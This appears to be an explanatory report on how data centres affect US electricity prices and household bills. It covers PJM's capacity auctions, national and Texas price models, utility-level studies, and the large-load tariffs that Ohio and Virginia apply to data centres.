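Neighbours' bills can rise even when the average price falls, because large customers usually pay less per kilowatt-hour than households. If the data centre adds $0.2 billion of cost, the average falls to 13.3 cents. But if it pays only 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, it covers $0.16 billion of that cost, and the remaining $0.04 billion raises everyone else's average to 14.4 cents. Neighbours gain only if the data centre pays more than the cost it adds, which depends on its contract and on how regulators divide shared costs.

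Watten and colleagues derive a more formal version of the average-cost condition. If nothing prevents companies from building new capacity, the average price falls when the cost of generating one more unit, plus the cost of keeping enough plants available, is below the present average. They expect this condition held almost everywhere in the United States in the decade to 2024, and their statistical study of past retail prices is consistent with this. But they warn that limits on new supply could reverse the effect. Those limits have since become severe in the region with the most data centres.

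### How PJM's capacity auctions set a price

PJM Interconnection runs the grid and wholesale electricity market in 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, an area that includes northern Virginia. It normally buys capacity at auction three years ahead, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026), but held the last two auctions only about two years ahead.

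PJM forecasts the highest demand in the year it is buying for, adds a reserve, and draws a demand curve showing how much it will pay for each amount of capacity. Power plant owners and companies that can get customers to cut their use on request then offer capacity at a price. PJM counts only the output it expects from a plant when the grid is under most strain. The auction price is where the offers meet the demand curve, as Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction* (2026) explains. Every accepted seller receives that price, except where limited transmission gives part of the region a separate one. When supply is short, a higher demand forecast can therefore raise what PJM pays even for plants that have run for decades.

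PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026) gives the prices and totals below. The data-centre loads come from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

| Year of supply (from June) | Price per MW per day | Auction total | Data-centre load in the peak forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2bn | not stated |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7bn | 7.9 GW |
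| 2026/27 | $329.17 (cap) | $16.1bn | 12.0 GW |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (cap) | $16.4bn | 17.1 GW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (cap) | $16.4bn | 21.5 GW |

A kilowatt of capacity thus cost about $11 a year at the 2024/25 price and costs $119 at the latest one.

Demand is only part of the reason for high prices. The Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission, the state's regulator, also blames the retirement of old plants and the slow arrival of new ones. In the latest auction, new plants and upgrades added only 525 MW, while coal-fired capacity on offer fell by more than 3,500 MW. High prices should attract investors, but the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concludes that they are put off by uncertainty about how many data centres will be built and by PJM's continuing plans to change the market rules.

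The price cap began with a complaint from the office of Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro. S&P Global (2025) reported that PJM agreed to a maximum price of about $325 and a minimum of about $175, and that federal regulators approved the deal in April 2025 for two auctions. The arrangement now covers four auctions, according to the American Public Power Association, and prices have reached the cap in all three held so far.

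PJM estimates that without the cap, the latest auction price would have been $554.72 and the total cost would have been $13.3 billion higher. This assumes sellers would have made the same offers, which PJM says it cannot know. Utility Dive reported that the market monitor put the saving from the cap in the two previous auctions at $13.1 billion.

PJM warns that the cap can also discourage investment in new supply. The latest auction left the region 6,831 MW short of its reliability target, with a reserve of 14.7% instead of 20%. PJM says the shortfall does not necessarily mean it will fail to meet demand, but it will have to run the grid with less spare capacity and at greater risk.

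### How much of the capacity cost comes from data centres

Monitoring Analytics compares each auction's result with what it would have been without any existing or forecast data-centre load. By this method, data centres account for $6.3 billion (38%) of the $16.4 billion total in the latest auction, and $29.4 billion (46%) of the total over the last four auctions.

Customers may not pay these sums in full. Many suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts with them, and PJM notes that the auction price does not affect the demand they cover this way. The cap lowers the monitor's estimate because it limits the price with data centres included.

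The 38% share overlaps with the effects of other causes, which may therefore explain more than the remaining 62%. Data centres and the shortage of power plants each increased the other's effect on the price. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Full of Cold Air*, put most of the blame on the auction's design. They rebuilt the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs and estimate that errors in PJM's version cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their employer, SemiAnalysis, sells access to the rebuilt model. Their argument is compatible with the monitor's, since a badly designed auction can make growth in demand more expensive.

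Much of the cost comes from data centres that do not exist yet. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) reports the monitor's finding that forecasts of future data centres raised the price in the auction for 2027/28 by 61%, while existing and committed ones raised it by only 4%. This resembles the 17-cent case in the example above, except that each auction commits customers for one year instead of several decades.

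The forecasts may well be too high. PJM had planned a special purchase of 6,800 MW to fill its shortfall. By November 2026, utilities had cut their forecasts for large customers so much that analysts at the investment bank Jefferies thought the purchase could shrink to 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). The market monitor and the state officials who represent electricity customers then asked PJM to postpone its next regular auction, planned for December, until it had removed data centres from the forecast. They argued that going ahead could cost consumers billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

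Capacity is also a smaller part of the wholesale bill than the attention it receives suggests. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, up from $76.16 a year earlier. More than 60% of the increase came from energy itself, whose cost reached $155 per MWh in January. Monitoring Analytics attributes $11.11 of the 2026 cost, or about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, to the effect of data centres on capacity prices. That figure excludes anything data centres added to energy or transmission costs (Utility Dive, 2026).

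### A national model of wholesale energy prices

Kay and colleagues estimate that missing effect in the October 2026 revision of their paper. They find that by 2025 data centres had raised wholesale energy prices by 6.9% nationally and by 15.0% in northern Virginia. In their preferred scenario, the national effect reaches 12.3% by 2028.

The paper's first version, from March 2026, explains the basic method. The researchers calculated the running cost of nearly every large fossil-fuelled generating unit in the country, 3,368 in all, from what each spends on fuel, maintenance and pollution permits. For each hour, they found the cheapest combination of units that could meet demand, allowing for breakdowns and maintenance. They then repeated the calculation without data centres. The estimated effect on price is the difference between the two calculations in the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour.

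Few data centres disclose how much power they draw, so the researchers had to make assumptions about their use. About a third did not report their capacity. The March version tested several cases, from every site running at full power all the time to sites using half the middle estimate.

The October version divides the country into 23 regional markets that trade electricity over lines with limited capacity. Trade spreads the price increases to regions with few data centres, so a household can pay more because of data centres several states away. The March version did not model how trade would respond. It estimated that wholesale prices would rise by about 20% by 2028 with moderate construction, and by 50% if data centres ran at high power. The October estimate is lower, at 12.3%, which shows how much such forecasts depend on the model.

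About half of the extra money that generators receive goes to plants that would have run anyway and whose costs have not changed. Customers who pay market prices lose this money without getting any additional electricity. Where regulated utilities own the plants, there is often no market price, and the "price" in the model is only the cost of supplying one more unit of electricity. The national average therefore overstates what some customers pay.

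The model also assumes that generators offer power at cost, but companies with market power might charge more. It leaves out capacity payments and new power lines. A 6.9% increase in wholesale prices raises a household bill by much less, because wholesale energy is only part of the bill. If it makes up 40% of the bill, the bill rises by just under 3%.

### A Texas model that follows costs to households

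In a November 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues try to account for both wholesale prices and new transmission. They start with 371 current and planned data-centre projects in Texas, which would total 38.9 GW by 2030. In their main case, household electricity costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a household that uses 1,000 kWh.

Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of this increase. A planning model finds the cheapest combination of new plants, batteries and transmission for May to October, using 2023 weather. In the model, the data centres raise the average wholesale price from $26.43 to $37.67 per MWh, which adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour.

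Transmission accounts for the other 32%. A separate, more detailed model of an artificial grid resembling the Texas one identifies lines that would overload if another line failed. Strengthening them would cost $32.4 billion, or $2.7 billion a year spread over 40 years at 8% interest. Texas divides such costs by each customer's use at the moment of highest demand in each of the four summer months. Data centres would pay about $0.8 billion of the annual cost. A household whose demand at those moments is twice its average would pay 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour towards the upgrades.

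The result changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change to the main case | Increase in household cost |
|---|---|
| None | 1.64 cents per kWh |
| Weather of other years, 2019–2022, and 2023 | 1.28–2.26 cents |
| Companies can build gas plants beside the data centres | 0.92 cents |
| Data centres pay none of the new transmission cost | 1.87 cents |

Some of the study's choices probably make its main estimate too high. It assumes that developers build every project, that each one runs at 90% of its capacity, and that all the power comes through the public grid. Smith and colleagues estimate that US data centres use only about half of their connection capacity. The calculation also holds existing fixed charges constant, so it leaves out any saving from spreading those costs over more sales.

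Even if only a quarter of the announced data-centre load is built, higher wholesale prices still add 0.67 cents, because that much new demand requires new power plants and prices have to rise enough to pay for them.

Other choices make the estimate too low. Texas has no capacity auction, so plants must earn back much of their cost in a few hours of very high prices. The main case ignores the part of any price above $5,000 per MWh, the legal limit on offers. When the researchers instead simulated the rule that Texas uses to raise prices when reserves run low, the wholesale effect alone was 0.81 cents with 2023 weather, but 2.34 to 2.89 cents with weather from the other four years.

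The split of the total between wholesale prices and transmission is also uncertain. The planning model estimates that new transmission would cost $0.14 billion a year, about a twentieth of the detailed model's figure. If new lines cost as much as the detailed model estimates, the cheapest plan might include fewer of them, and wholesale prices could be higher. The researchers did not rerun the planning model with the higher transmission costs.

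Households might not notice the higher costs at first, because many Texans buy electricity at a fixed price. Their supplier would absorb the increase until it could charge more in a new contract.

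## Have data centres raised household electricity bills so far?

By 2024, data centres had probably changed the average American household's electricity bill by no more than a few dollars a month, and researchers disagree about whether they had raised or lowered it. The PJM region has been an exception since June 2025, when much higher capacity prices began to reach customers.

The share of people who blamed data centres for higher electricity prices rose from 28% in summer 2025 to 53% by early summer 2026, according to Heatmap polls cited in *Rising Electricity Rates*, a brief from the National Center for Energy Analytics, a US think tank.

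Some researchers estimate how much data centres raised electricity prices, while others estimate what share of a past increase data centres caused. The two percentages are easy to confuse. If the price rose from 14 to 18 cents per kilowatt-hour and data centres caused 4% of the increase, they added 0.16 cents, or only about 1% of the original price.

The average US residential electricity price in July 2026 was 18.31 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to preliminary federal data in EconoTimes' *MIT Paper Estimates Data Centers Raised U.S. Residential Power Rates 2.1%* (2026). At that price, a household that uses 1,000 kWh a month pays about $183, and a 1% rise adds $1.83.

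### Why simple comparisons can mislead

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, found that electricity prices rose less from 2019 to 2024 in US states where demand grew than in other states. Virginia, which has the most data centres, had price increases close to the national average.

*Data centers make easy targets for rising energy bills*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses this result to argue that data centres are scapegoats. But the correlation does not show that data centres lower prices. Developers look for cheap power, so they may build in states where prices would have stayed low anyway. High prices can also drive factories away, which reduces demand in expensive states.

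The pattern did not hold in PJM, according to *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), a review by the energy consultancy E3 of 11 studies. E3 wrote the review independently, but the Data Center Coalition, an industry association, paid for it.

### The study that found lower prices

Watten and colleagues tried to account for developers choosing states with cheap electricity, and concluded that data centres had lowered residential electricity prices by about 6% between 2019 and 2024. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, and the third works at Watershed, a climate software company. Utilities largely fund EPRI, and they have an interest in the result because they earn money by serving data centres.

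The study used electricity prices in the 48 contiguous states from 2015 to 2024 and a commercial database that recorded 21.3 GW of new data-centre capacity. It then looked for an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a state's electricity prices only by influencing how many data centres it has. If prices vary with such a variable, data centres must be the reason.

They chose the length of highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947. Fibre-optic cables usually run beside these highways, and data centres need fibre. The planners of 1947 could not have known which states would have cheap electricity 70 years later.

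The calculation first predicts each state's data-centre capacity from its planned highways, population, economic output and household electricity sales. It then compares prices among states in the same region and year, allowing for the same characteristics. Prices are 3.5% lower for each additional unit of predicted capacity on the study's measure.

Highway length is a weak predictor of data-centre capacity. Its F-statistic, a measure of predictive strength, is 7.9 in the main estimate, and statisticians usually want it to be above 10. This weakness makes ordinary margins of error unreliable, so the researchers also calculated a range that allows for it, which runs from a price fall of 1.4% per unit to one of 12.1%. The range rules out a price increase, provided the highways meet the other condition, but leaves the size of the fall uncertain.

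The other condition is that highways are linked to electricity prices only through data centres. If states with long highways have cheap power for some other reason, the method wrongly attributes the low prices to data centres. The 1947 highway plan never changes, so the method mainly compares states with each other, not with their own past. California, Texas, Florida and New York add little to that comparison because each forms its own region in the study.

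The researchers found no effect when they compared changes from one year to the next. They suggest that savings take several years to appear, but they would also have found no effect if states with long highways had always had cheaper electricity.

### Did capacity really grow by 160%?

Watten and colleagues misread their study's units when they write that the average customer lived in a state where data-centre capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024. The figure comes from an average difference of 1.6 in the inverse hyperbolic sine of capacity, a function that behaves almost like a natural logarithm but also works when capacity is zero.

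A difference of 1.6 on a logarithmic scale means that capacity grew by a factor of e<sup>1.6</sup>, or about five, which is an increase of nearly 400%. The researchers' separate count of total capacity shows a 3.5-fold increase, also well above 160%.

The mistake doesn't affect the 6% fall in prices, because 1.6 units at 3.5% each give 5.6%. However, that fall is for a fivefold expansion of capacity. A doubling is 0.69 units, so it would lower prices by about 2.4%. The paper gives 3.5% for a doubling, and Watten and colleagues round this up to 4% in a short public summary. The Washington Post repeated the 4% in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Do Data Centers Have a Smaller Effect on Electricity Prices* (2026).

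The researchers also made an estimate using only data from 2019 to 2024. Its instrument is much stronger than the main estimate's, with an F-statistic of 21.6, and its effect is half as large. For the same fivefold growth, it implies that a $183 bill would fall by roughly 3%, or $5, compared with $11 in the main estimate. This conversion is approximate because the 2019 to 2024 estimate counts only capacity added since 2019.

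### Studies of utilities that found higher prices

*Who Pays for Growth?*, an MIT working paper by Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026), estimates that the arrival of a data centre raises residential electricity prices by 2.1%, or nearly $4 on a $183 bill, and the average price for all customers by 2.7%. The paper links data centre arrivals between 2010 and 2024 to electric utilities' prices, investments and regulatory decisions.

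At investor-owned utilities, the average price for all customers rises by 5.6%. These companies earn a return on their rate base, and Meeks and colleagues find that both investment and the rate base grow after a data centre arrives. Prices rise more in restructured markets and less where the utility ends up using its network more fully. This supports the argument that new customers can help pay for existing lines, but on average the saving was too small to prevent a price rise.

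The 2.1% applies only to utilities that gained a data centre, so it does not measure how much data centres raised prices nationally. The Washington Post's account blurs this distinction. The average is also a poor guide to the effect of size, since a data centre that opened in 2012 was usually far smaller than one of today's AI campuses. As in any such comparison, utilities that attract data centres may also have been about to invest more for other reasons.

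Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, found a smaller increase. They studied 385 data centres and 42 utilities that served them between 2020 and 2025. *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that data centres added $1.70 per MWh to residential prices, about 4% of the total increase over the period, and $5.40 per MWh to industrial prices, about 15% of the total increase.

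Data centres contributed 0.17 cents per kilowatt-hour to the rise in residential prices, which the 4% implies was about 4.25 cents in total. Their contribution is about 0.9% of the July 2026 price, or $1.70 a month for a household using 1,000 kWh. This is less than half the effect in the MIT paper. The 4% is a share of the price rise, so it can't be compared directly with that paper's 2.1%.

The project estimates what prices would have been without the new data centres by comparing price changes at utilities that gained them with changes elsewhere. According to the Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Watts behind the AI revolution*, it also uses the synthetic control method, which combines other utilities into a weighted average whose earlier prices followed the same path as those of the utility being studied. The estimates depend on how closely the comparison utilities resemble the ones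 being studied, and 42 utilities are a small part of the national total.

The researchers found a price increase from colocation sites but no discernible increase from sites belonging to the large technology companies. Those companies may sign contracts that cover more of the upgrade costs, or may choose places where the grid is stronger. The result does not prove that their sites have no effect.

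Until April 2026, Netessine was an Amazon Scholar, an academic who works part-time for Amazon. That connection matters because the finding is so favourable to the large technology companies. Harvard says the researchers received no research funding from the companies they discuss.

### County studies

Two county-level studies also found higher prices. The first is a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper by Fernando Alvarez and co-authors, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Data centers are good* (2026). It uses instrumental variables based on how close a county already was to long-distance fibre cables and on its share of the country's urban college population in 1980. The researchers combine these with the growth of data-centre revenue in China and the rest of the world, which reflects global demand for computing but not conditions in any one US county.

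Alvarez and colleagues find that data-centre growth raises local electricity prices. Watten and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, although both studies rely partly on fibre. The Alvarez method has the advantage of using instruments that change over time, so it depends less on permanent differences between places.

The other study, a Georgia Institute of Technology working paper, compares counties for three years before and after the opening of a data centre between 2010 and 2024. It finds a small average price increase in some counties. The results are weaker where effects are more likely to spill over into neighbouring areas. The researchers attribute this to measuring prices by county, while utilities recover their costs across larger territories.

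### How wholesale increases shrink before they reach households

Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt, of the University of Southern California (USC), traced data centres' effect on electricity prices from individual points on the grid to households. Hiatt also co-wrote the NCEA brief that presents their results. NCEA blames rising rates on policies that favour wind and solar power, so it has a reason to play down other causes. However, the study's results for wholesale prices are less reassuring than the brief's advice not to blame data centres.

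In California, the researchers studied prices at individual substations and similar points between 2020 and 2025. The local price includes a congestion charge when a line is too full to carry more cheap power. The arrival of data centres raised this charge by $1.45 to $2.30 per MWh compared with similar locations that had none.

The study also covered 55 larger price zones in PJM, Texas and the central United States, spanning about 30 states. Total wholesale prices in these zones rose by $3.44 per MWh in the year after a data centre arrived. The increase came from running more expensive power plants, not from congestion.

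If suppliers passed on all of the $3.44, a household using 1,000 kWh a month would pay $3.44 more. The effect on retail prices from 2015 to 2025 was much smaller. When a utility's data-centre capacity doubled, its residential prices were 0.62% higher, which added about $1 a month to the same household's bill. Utilities average their costs over many customers, and large utilities often fix the price of their power in advance.

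The retail result is a correlation, and the researchers warn that it may overstate the effect because prices may be rising for other reasons in places that attract data centres. They found the increase mainly among electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities, and found no statistically significant effect at investor-owned utilities, which serve 68% of customers.

Kiran Garimella of Rutgers University and his collaborators used household bills instead of utility prices. They matched 2,277 data centres to the electricity bills that households reported in 22,834 ZIP codes (postal areas) across 24 states from 2014 to 2024. In the New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Are Data Centers Raising Your Electric Bill?* (2026), Garimella reports that bills were $2.09 a month higher in ZIP codes with a data centre, against an average of $164.

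That increase was on the border of statistical significance. It fell to $0.90 when Garimella compared ZIP codes whose bills had been similar beforehand, and was $1.84 after he allowed for income. Neither of these estimates was statistically significant.

Garimella treats the results for whole utility territories as the most important check, because regulators set rates at that level. The estimated effect on bills was an increase of $0.35 a month, or a decrease of $2.00 when territories with more households were given more weight. Neither estimate differed significantly from zero. Bills depend on both price and use, so if households used less electricity because prices rose, their bills would hide part of the effect.

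### The results side by side

The dollar amounts are for a household using 1,000 kWh a month at July 2026 prices, except Garimella's, which are for the households in that study.

| Study | Data | Main result | Change in monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | 48 states, 2015–24 | Residential prices 6% lower after growth in 2019–24 | −$11 |
| Meeks and colleagues | Utilities, 2010–24 | Residential prices 2.1% higher after a data centre arrives | +$4 |
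| Rana, Kaps and Netessine | 42 utilities, 2020–25 | Data centres caused 4% of the residential increase | +$1.70 |
| Ryu and Hiatt | Utilities, 2015–25 | Residential prices 0.62% higher when capacity doubles | +$1 |
| Garimella | Households in 24 states, 2014–24 | No significant effect across utility territories | −$2.00 to +$0.35 |
| Alvarez and co-authors | Counties | Higher electricity prices | no dollar figure |
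| Georgia Tech | Counties, 2010–24 | Small increase in some counties | no dollar figure |
| LBNL and Brattle | States, 2019–24 | Smaller price increases where demand grew (correlation only) | no dollar figure |

### Why the studies disagree

The estimates differ partly because they are for different increases in capacity. Ryu and Hiatt estimate the effect of a doubling, while the 6% from Watten and colleagues reflects a fivefold increase. If the USC correlation also held for a fivefold increase, prices would rise by about 1.4%, or $2.60 a month, which is closer to the MIT result but no closer to EPRI's.

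A comparison between neighbouring ZIP codes would show little if a data centre had raised everyone's bill. A utility generally charges the same rates across its territory, so households ten miles from a data centre pay as much towards its power lines as those next door. Garimella tested whether other ZIP codes served by the same utility also paid more and found no sign that they did, which makes it less likely that the comparison missed a large effect.

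The utility is the best unit for studying retail prices. The four studies with results at that level put the effect of data centres on household bills between a fall of $2 and a rise of $4 a month. This is stronger evidence than EPRI's comparison of states. States are big enough to contain whole utilities, but the EPRI study includes only 48 of them, and they differ in many other ways.

The studies conflict more seriously on which kinds of utility saw increases. Meeks and colleagues find them mainly at investor-owned utilities, whereas Ryu and Hiatt find them mainly at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. One possible reason is that Meeks and colleagues cover earlier data centre arrivals and treat each as an event, while Ryu and Hiatt measure changes in capacity. Either result is plausible, because investor-owned utilities profit from building more and small utilities are more exposed to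 wholesale prices. Resolving the conflict would require more research on the same set of utilities.

The evidence on spare capacity is also mixed. Meeks and colleagues find smaller price increases where the use of the network improves, as theory predicts. Rana, Kaps and Netessine find smaller effects on households where utilities already used their infrastructure heavily and had experience with large industrial customers. If idle lines were the main source of savings, the benefit should have been greatest where utilities used their infrastructure least. The smaller effects may instead be due to experienced utilities writing better contracts.

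### What local comparisons miss

All of these methods compare places with more data centres to places with fewer, so they cannot detect an increase that both groups share. A data centre in Virginia can raise the price of electricity across PJM, which raises bills in New Jersey too. A study that compares Virginia with New Jersey subtracts that shared increase and measures only the difference between the two states.

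New Jersey has only 50 of the 2,277 data centres in Garimella's study, compared with 552 in Virginia. But residential bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% on 1 June 2025, after the price in PJM's capacity auction jumped, according to the lab's *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (2026). PJM's market monitor attributed 63% of the cost of that auction to data centres. If data centres caused the same share of the rise in bills, they raised bills by 11% to 13%, at least five times the MIT estimate.

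The true figure could be lower, because that share overlaps with the effect of the power-plant shortage. The monitor's estimate for the first half of 2026, about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, would add a similar amount, $11, to a monthly bill for 1,000 kWh if suppliers passed on the full cost. Half that amount would still exceed every increase in the table.

NRDC, an environmental group, argues in *AI Should Pull Its Own (Electric) Weight* that data centres are already raising wholesale prices generally. Kay and colleagues' model supports this, but the 6.9% increase it estimates in wholesale energy prices would raise household bills by less than 3%. So in most of the country, the shared effect that local studies miss probably adds a few dollars a month to a household's bill.

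Most of the studies also stop in 2024, before the jump in PJM's capacity price reached customers and before most of the large AI campuses opened, so they can't show the effect of either. According to *The effects of load growth on electricity prices in the United States*, a literature review from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, residential electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024 but rose more than twice as fast in 2025. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, supported the review.

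The cost of new lines can take even longer to appear on bills, because a utility has to build the lines and then ask its regulator to approve higher rates. Garimella found signs of higher bills four to five years after a data centre opened, but few places in the data had records that long, and the delay was not clear at utility level. If the delay is real, households have yet to pay for much of the grid that utilities built for data centres opened since 2022.

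### What else has raised electricity bills

Average residential electricity prices in the United States rose by about 20% between 2021 and 2024. The cost of natural gas was a major reason, because gas-fired plants often set the wholesale price. Garimella found that bills rose after 2021 whether or not a data centre was nearby.

Much of the increase also reflected general inflation. Watten and colleagues calculate that average electricity prices for all customers rose by 5.2% a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than core consumer prices, which exclude food and energy.

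Utilities are replacing ageing equipment and protecting their networks against wildfires and storms, which adds to the cost of the grid, according to *The data center boom is colliding with the grid's hardest problems* (2026) from Harvard University's Salata Institute. In California, average electricity prices rose by about 40% between 2019 and 2024, mainly because of wildfire costs, while data centres grew only modestly. Tech Brew's *Yes, your electric bill is rising* (2026) names gas prices and the ageing grid as bigger causes of rising bills than data centres.

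By Rana, Kaps and Netessine's figures, a monthly bill for 1,000 kWh rose by about $42.50 from 2020 to 2025 at the utilities they studied. Data centres account for $1.70 of that increase and other causes for nearly $41. Netessine names gas prices, the ageing grid, wildfires and hurricanes as the main reasons for the increase.

NCEA blames the loss of power plants that can run on demand, and the regulators and activists who pushed for wind and solar power in their place. The USC study measured the effect of data centres and did not test this explanation. Plant closures have contributed to the shortage in PJM, but that is not evidence about the cost of wind and solar power nationally.

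Data centres can also contribute to some of these other causes, which makes the causes harder to separate. Power plants burn more gas to supply data centres, which can raise the price of gas for everyone. Watten and colleagues estimate that data centres accounted for only about 2% of US gas use in 2024, including the gas that power plants burned to supply them. They expected a small effect on price because exports linked US gas to a much larger world market.

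That link weakened in 2026. The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz pushed US gas exports to the export terminals' full capacity. Once terminals are full, extra demand at home has to compete for domestic supply, so data centre growth can raise US gas prices more than before.

### Which households pay

In a study published in *Nature Energy* in November 2026, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You of Cornell University analysed four large US grids from 2020 to 2025 and about 4,000 existing and proposed data centres. They estimate that growth in data centres led to $8.25 billion of infrastructure costs in 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that data centres paid 38% of this and that the other 62%, or $5.13 billion, fell largely on residents.

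Spread over the roughly 130 million US households, $5.13 billion would come to a little over $3 a month each. The average would be higher for households on the four grids. Much of this money may not have appeared on bills yet, because customers repay investment in power lines over decades.

Feng and You find that lower-income and rural households bore a disproportionate share of the burden, according to CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income*. One reason is that any rise in electricity prices takes a larger share of a poorer household's income, because people need to heat and cool their homes whatever they earn. An extra $4 a month is 0.24% of an annual income of $20,000, but less than 0.05% of an income of $100,000.

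Rural households often buy power from cooperatives, which have fewer customers to share costs and are less able to protect themselves against higher wholesale prices. The price increases that Ryu and Hiatt found at cooperatives fit this part of the Cornell result, but the MIT finding does not, because the largest increases there were at investor-owned utilities, which serve most city residents.

Living near data centres does not make lower-income households pay more for electricity. Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber find that data centres are not systematically located in poorer communities or in those with more non-white residents. Grid costs are spread across a whole utility or region, so a household can face higher bills without living near a data centre.

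The studies also disagree about how costs are split between households and businesses. Rana, Kaps and Netessine find that industrial customers faced a larger increase than households. Watten and colleagues find no sign that growth in business demand shifts costs onto households. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that the state's rates correctly assigned costs to the customers responsible for them, including data centres, but warned that future growth could still raise household bills.

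*Virginia's Data Center Alley Is a Cautionary Tale for Equity and Climate*, from the progressive think tank the Roosevelt Institute, reports that Virginia households will pay 55% of the nearly $8 billion that Dominion, the state's largest utility, plans to spend on infrastructure. But that infrastructure will serve other customers as well as data centres, so the 55% is not the households' share of data-centre costs.

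The auditors and the Cornell researchers could both be right. Regulators usually divide the cost of shared power lines according to how much each group of customers uses them. Households may pay the correct share under that rule and still help pay for a line that the utility would not have built without data centres.

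## Can rules and contracts make data centres pay the grid costs they cause?

Rules and contracts can make a data centre pay for the lines and substations a utility builds for it, but they do much less to stop increases in shared wholesale and capacity prices. State regulators' main tool is the large-load tariff, a price schedule and contract for very large customers. Latitude Media's *Why energy bills keep rising* reports that 25 US utilities had adopted or proposed one by July 2026.

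### How a large-load tariff works

Regulators group similar customers into classes and divide a utility's costs among the classes. If data centres share a class with factories and hospitals, the factories and hospitals help pay for equipment that only the data centres needed. A separate class lets the regulator charge data centres for that equipment. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (2026) explains that hyperscale sites don't use low-voltage local wires, so the costs in dispute are mainly those of transmission and generation.

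The other terms protect the utility's existing customers if a data centre closes early or never opens. The data centre pays each month for most of the power it has reserved, even if it uses none. A long contract keeps these payments coming while the utility recovers its investment, and an exit fee replaces some of them if the data centre leaves. Collateral, such as a bank guarantee, covers the risk of bankruptcy. The data centre may also have to pay in advance for equipment that serves only its site.

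The *Large Load Policy Guide* (2026), which the energy consultancy Synapse wrote for New Mexico's regulator, also recommends rules for counting related sites together. Without them, a developer could split a 100 MW campus into five 20 MW contracts and avoid a tariff that starts at 25 MW.

### What a 100 MW customer would owe in Ohio

AEP Ohio, an investor-owned utility, has had a data-centre tariff since July 2025. According to the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO, 2025), the tariff came from a settlement between the company, the commission's staff, the state's official advocate for households and other parties. It covers new data centres above 25 MW. Data centres that had already signed contracts keep easier terms.

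Data centres in Ohio can buy their electricity from competing suppliers, so the tariff's minimum payment covers only delivery. AEP Ohio's tariff book (2026) sets the main delivery charge for a site on the high-voltage grid at $6.74 a month per kilowatt of billing demand. Billing demand is normally the customer's highest use in any half-hour of the month, but the tariff sets a floor. For contracts above 75 MW, the floor is 57.5 MW plus the contracted power above 75 MW, capped at 85% of total contracted power.

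A 100 MW contract therefore has a minimum of 82.5 MW. The minimum is exactly 85% only for contracts above about 117 MW, though summaries of the tariff usually give that figure. The table shows the monthly charge for a customer with a 100 MW contract that never uses more than 50 MW.

| Rule | Billing demand | Monthly charge |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays only for what it uses | 50 MW | $337,000 |
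| Terms for data centres that signed before the tariff | 60 MW | $404,400 |
| Tariff for new data centres | 82.5 MW | $556,050 |

The new customer would owe $219,050 a month more than if it paid only for the power it used, an increase of 65%. It would also owe $26,800 a month in fixed fees, plus smaller charges and taxes. The extra $219,050 is modest compared with the cost of the electricity. At PJM's wholesale price in early 2026, running at 50 MW around the clock would cost about $4.2 million a month. A well-funded company can easily afford the minimum payment, which matters mainly as insurance for other customers.

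The contract lasts eight years, plus up to four years while the site builds up to full power. With the slowest build-up the tariff allows, the minimum payments and fixed fees would total about $77 million over 12 years at current rates. The customer must provide half of this, about $38 million, as collateral when it signs. Companies with strong credit ratings and cash worth more than ten times the collateral are exempt, so the requirement mainly affects smaller developers.

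Under AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff*, a customer can leave early only after its fifth year at full power, and must then pay 36 months of minimum charges. The contract has 36 months left at that point, so leaving at the earliest date saves nothing. If the customer cancels before the site opens, or delays it by more than 12 months, it must repay the full cost of what AEP Ohio has built.

Virginia's new tariff also covers generation. From January 2027, Dominion customers that need 25 MW or more must pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their generation demand (WYDaily, 2025). A customer that contracted for 100 MW but used only half of it would still pay for 85 MW of transmission and distribution and 60 MW of generation. Contracts must last at least 14 years. Unlike Ohio's tariff, which is specific to data centres, Virginia's applies to any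 customer of that size.

### Why shared prices can still rise

A tariff can charge a data centre for its substation, but not for the higher wholesale price its neighbours pay for their electricity.

In Zhou and colleagues' model of Texas, a tariff that made data centres pay for all the new transmission would still leave households with about two-thirds of the increase in their costs, because that part comes from wholesale prices.

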